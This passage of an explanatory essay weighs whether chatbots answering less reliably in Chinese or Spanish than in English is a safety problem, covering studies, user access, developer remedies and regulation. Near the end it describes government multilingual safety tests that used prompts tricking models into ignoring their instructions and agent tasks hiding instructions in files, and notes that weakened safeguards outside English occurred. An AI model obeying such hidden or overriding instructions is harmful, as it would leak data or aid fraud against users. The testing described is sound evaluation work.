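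The 16-point gap on ordinary questions is too large to attribute to chance, even if the six models' answers to each question count as a single observation. Its exact size is less certain. The researchers asked each question once and chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have. The analysts also had to use judgement in grading completeness, and they knew which language they were reading. To check their consistency, they compared 300 answers side by side, from questions where their English and Spanish grades differed most.

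The cause is unclear. In an interview that ISD summarises, de la Fuente mentioned a shortage of Spanish sources as a possible reason. But the study found that each model cited a similar mix of sources in both languages, and its recommendations attribute the gap mostly to models leaving out information they had, rather than to missing knowledge. Skipped web searches may have contributed. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

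De la Fuente and colleagues expect similar gaps in other languages, but they tested only Spanish, so the 16-point gap can't be applied to Chinese. The study shows that a widely used language with plenty of training text can still have a large gap on local rules. The closest Chinese equivalent would be a Chinese speaker in the United States or Canada asking about the law there.

### What a user can notice

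Someone who asks a chatbot a question normally sees one answer in one language. A bilingual user can ask again in the other language and compare the answers, but this checks only one question. Detecting a difference of a few errors per hundred takes hundreds of paired questions with known answers.

Individual errors are sometimes easier to spot. A doctor might recognise a wrong dose, and a careful reader might follow a link and find that the source contradicts the answer. Omissions are harder to spot, because an answer that leaves out the provisional ballot or a drug warning looks as complete as one that includes it.

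In a June 2026 KFF poll, most people who used AI were confident that they could tell true information from false, and KFF suggests that this may be why few of them check what it tells them. People were less confident in an older KFF poll, in which 56% of all adults and half of AI users were not confident that they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. Neither result measures how well people can tell the difference.

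The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is the same for every user, so a Chinese speaker can't learn from it that the risk is higher in Chinese, or higher for drug interactions than for anatomy. The third premise therefore holds for error rates but is too strong for individual answers.

### Choosing another chatbot

A user whose chatbot does badly in Chinese could switch to a better one, since the gap between rival models is often larger than the gap between languages. This is a good reply to the argument that uneven reliability is a safety problem, but only in some places, because which models are available depends on where the user lives.

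ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's list of supported places left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. An undated copy of the list by the software company MiniTool includes Taiwan, Singapore and the United States, but not mainland China or Hong Kong. OpenAI may block or suspend the accounts of people who use ChatGPT from an unsupported place, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Travellers can also have trouble logging in, so a Chinese speaker from New York could lose access while visiting family in Guangdong.

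The restriction does not prevent all access. Researchers in Beijing were able to use GPT-4.5 when they tested chatbots on consumer health questions. But a patient whose account may be blocked at any time cannot rely on the service as an alternative.

For many people in mainland China, losing access to ChatGPT may make little difference to the accuracy of the answers they get, because Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese-developed models did as well as or better than OpenAI's on most of the Chinese medical examinations. These models may be less suitable for Hong Kong, which has its own legal system and health service. A mainland model may read Chinese very well but still give the mainland's rule instead of Hong Kong's. ABC News reported that the Hong Kong government was testing its own tool, partly because it had difficulty getting companies such as Microsoft and Google to subsidise such projects.

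Chinese speakers in Taipei, Singapore or New York have a wider choice of models, but they need answers in Chinese about local rules. A model's score on a mainland examination is weak evidence of how well it can answer those questions.

People can switch models, but those who have only an overall score or an English score can't tell which model is safest in Chinese. This gives developers a reason to publish results by language.

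### When the alternative is no adviser

A chatbot that is more reliable in one language than another can still be much better than no advice. In another invented example, 20 of every 100 people with a certain urgent symptom would wrongly stay at home if they had no advice. With a chatbot, 5 would do so if they asked in English and 6 if they asked in Chinese. Withdrawing the Chinese service to remove this gap would be a mistake, because 14 more of every 100 Chinese speakers with the symptom would wrongly stay at home.

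Some people are in this position. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who used AI for health said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason. Chinese speakers abroad may also have no doctor nearby who speaks Chinese.

Most users, however, have other sources of advice. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and that the most common major reason for using AI was wanting quick answers. West Health reports that more than half of those who use AI for health do so before or after seeing a doctor. For these people, a wrong answer can delay better advice or compete with it.

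Comparing the model with no adviser is also a poor way to defend errors that the developer could easily prevent. A clinic in a town without other doctors does far more good than harm, but it should still fix a faulty thermometer. The objection is a decisive reason not to withdraw a useful service, but a much weaker reason not to improve it or tell users about its weak points.

### What developers can do

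Developers can already measure part of the gap at little cost by publishing Chinese and English scores from the same translated test. But multiple-choice scores would miss most of the faults the election study found, because a model can choose the right option and still leave out a deadline in a written answer. Measuring these faults requires free-text questions and graders who know both the subject and the language, which costs much more, so the fourth premise is easier to defend for accuracy than for completeness or harm.

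Supplying the relevant local guideline and training models on paired questions both reduce the gap in some tests, but neither works reliably everywhere. De la Fuente and colleagues predict that general progress in models won't close the gap. They want developers to treat it as a priority of its own and to hold answers in other languages to the same standard of completeness as English ones. Their prediction is a guess from one round of testing, but it fits the results of *HealMed*, in which newer models did not have consistently smaller gaps.

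Disclosure takes less work, but it has to be specific. A general warning that Chinese answers are less reliable would mislead people who ask about Chinese law or herbal medicine, for which Chinese is often the better choice. It could also lead people with weak English to translate their symptoms badly. A notice that a model more often misses drug interactions in Chinese would be more useful, because users would know which answers to check with a pharmacist.

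The safety argument concerns an avoidable risk to the person asking in Chinese. Making the English answers worse, which philosophers call levelling down, would close the gap without reducing that risk, so the possibility of levelling down is a weak objection to the argument. Refusing medical questions in Chinese is a less obvious version of the same mistake, because it would lower the number of wrong Chinese answers but also take away the correct ones.

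A more realistic worry is that improving a model in one language may make it slightly worse in another, as happened with Gemma3-12B in English when Liu, Qi and colleagues trained it for consistency. If most users asked in English, such a change could increase the total number of errors. The effect on harm would depend on which errors changed, so the developer would have to check the dangerous ones separately.

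On balance, uneven reliability is a safety problem for particular models and uses. A model that regularly misses a serious drug warning in Chinese but gives it in English has a safety problem, and a developer who knows this and says nothing is at fault. A two-point gap on examination questions is much weaker evidence, because the errors behind it could all be harmless, but it is a good reason to look for dangerous ones.

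### Official tests and rules

Several governments already treat language as part of AI safety, though mainly in connection with misuse. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise led by Singapore. Public bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, kept their safeguards in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Native speakers judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided enabling harm.

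Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. Both models did better on English prompts than on Mandarin ones. In the Cantonese comparison, answers acceptable only in English were about as common as answers acceptable only in Cantonese. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages. The models also sometimes replied in English to a Chinese prompt, which is useless to someone who can't read English.

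The exercise ran into two problems that also affect medical tests. First, an AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 10.6% of the Mandarin answers, often because it passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. Second, laws differ between countries. The Cantonese team wrote its prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, one prompt about copying a T. S. Eliot poem no longer tested a misuse, because his copyright had expired in Canada.

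These tests don't measure whether a model answers specialist questions correctly. The election study found a gap on ordinary questions but almost none on false claims, which shows why one kind of test can't replace the other. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes cautioned against treating the results as a sign that any system is safe to release. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are now old, so the methods have more lasting value than the scores.

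The next joint exercise tested agents rather than chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud in nine languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others looked harmless but hid an instruction in a file or left out details the agent needed to act safely. Human graders also recorded whether the agent invented facts and whether it kept to the user's language. These checks come closer to measuring reliability, but the tasks involved fraud and data leaks rather than medical or legal advice.

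The World Health Organization's guidance on large AI models in health care asks organisations that deploy the models to offer them in languages and scripts that reach people who would otherwise be left out, and to request that developers support several languages. This covers whether a service is available in a language, but not whether it is equally accurate in that language. The guidance also recommends independent audits after release, with published results for different types of user. Its examples are age, race and disability, but auditors could also report results by language. Governments decide whether to make any of these recommendations law.

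On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks from ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users, undergo independent audits and give access to data. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The risk assessment could compare errors by language, and outside researchers with access to the data could check it.

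China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They prohibit false and harmful information and require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. They also require steps against discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, nationality, region and health. The list is open-ended but does not mention language.
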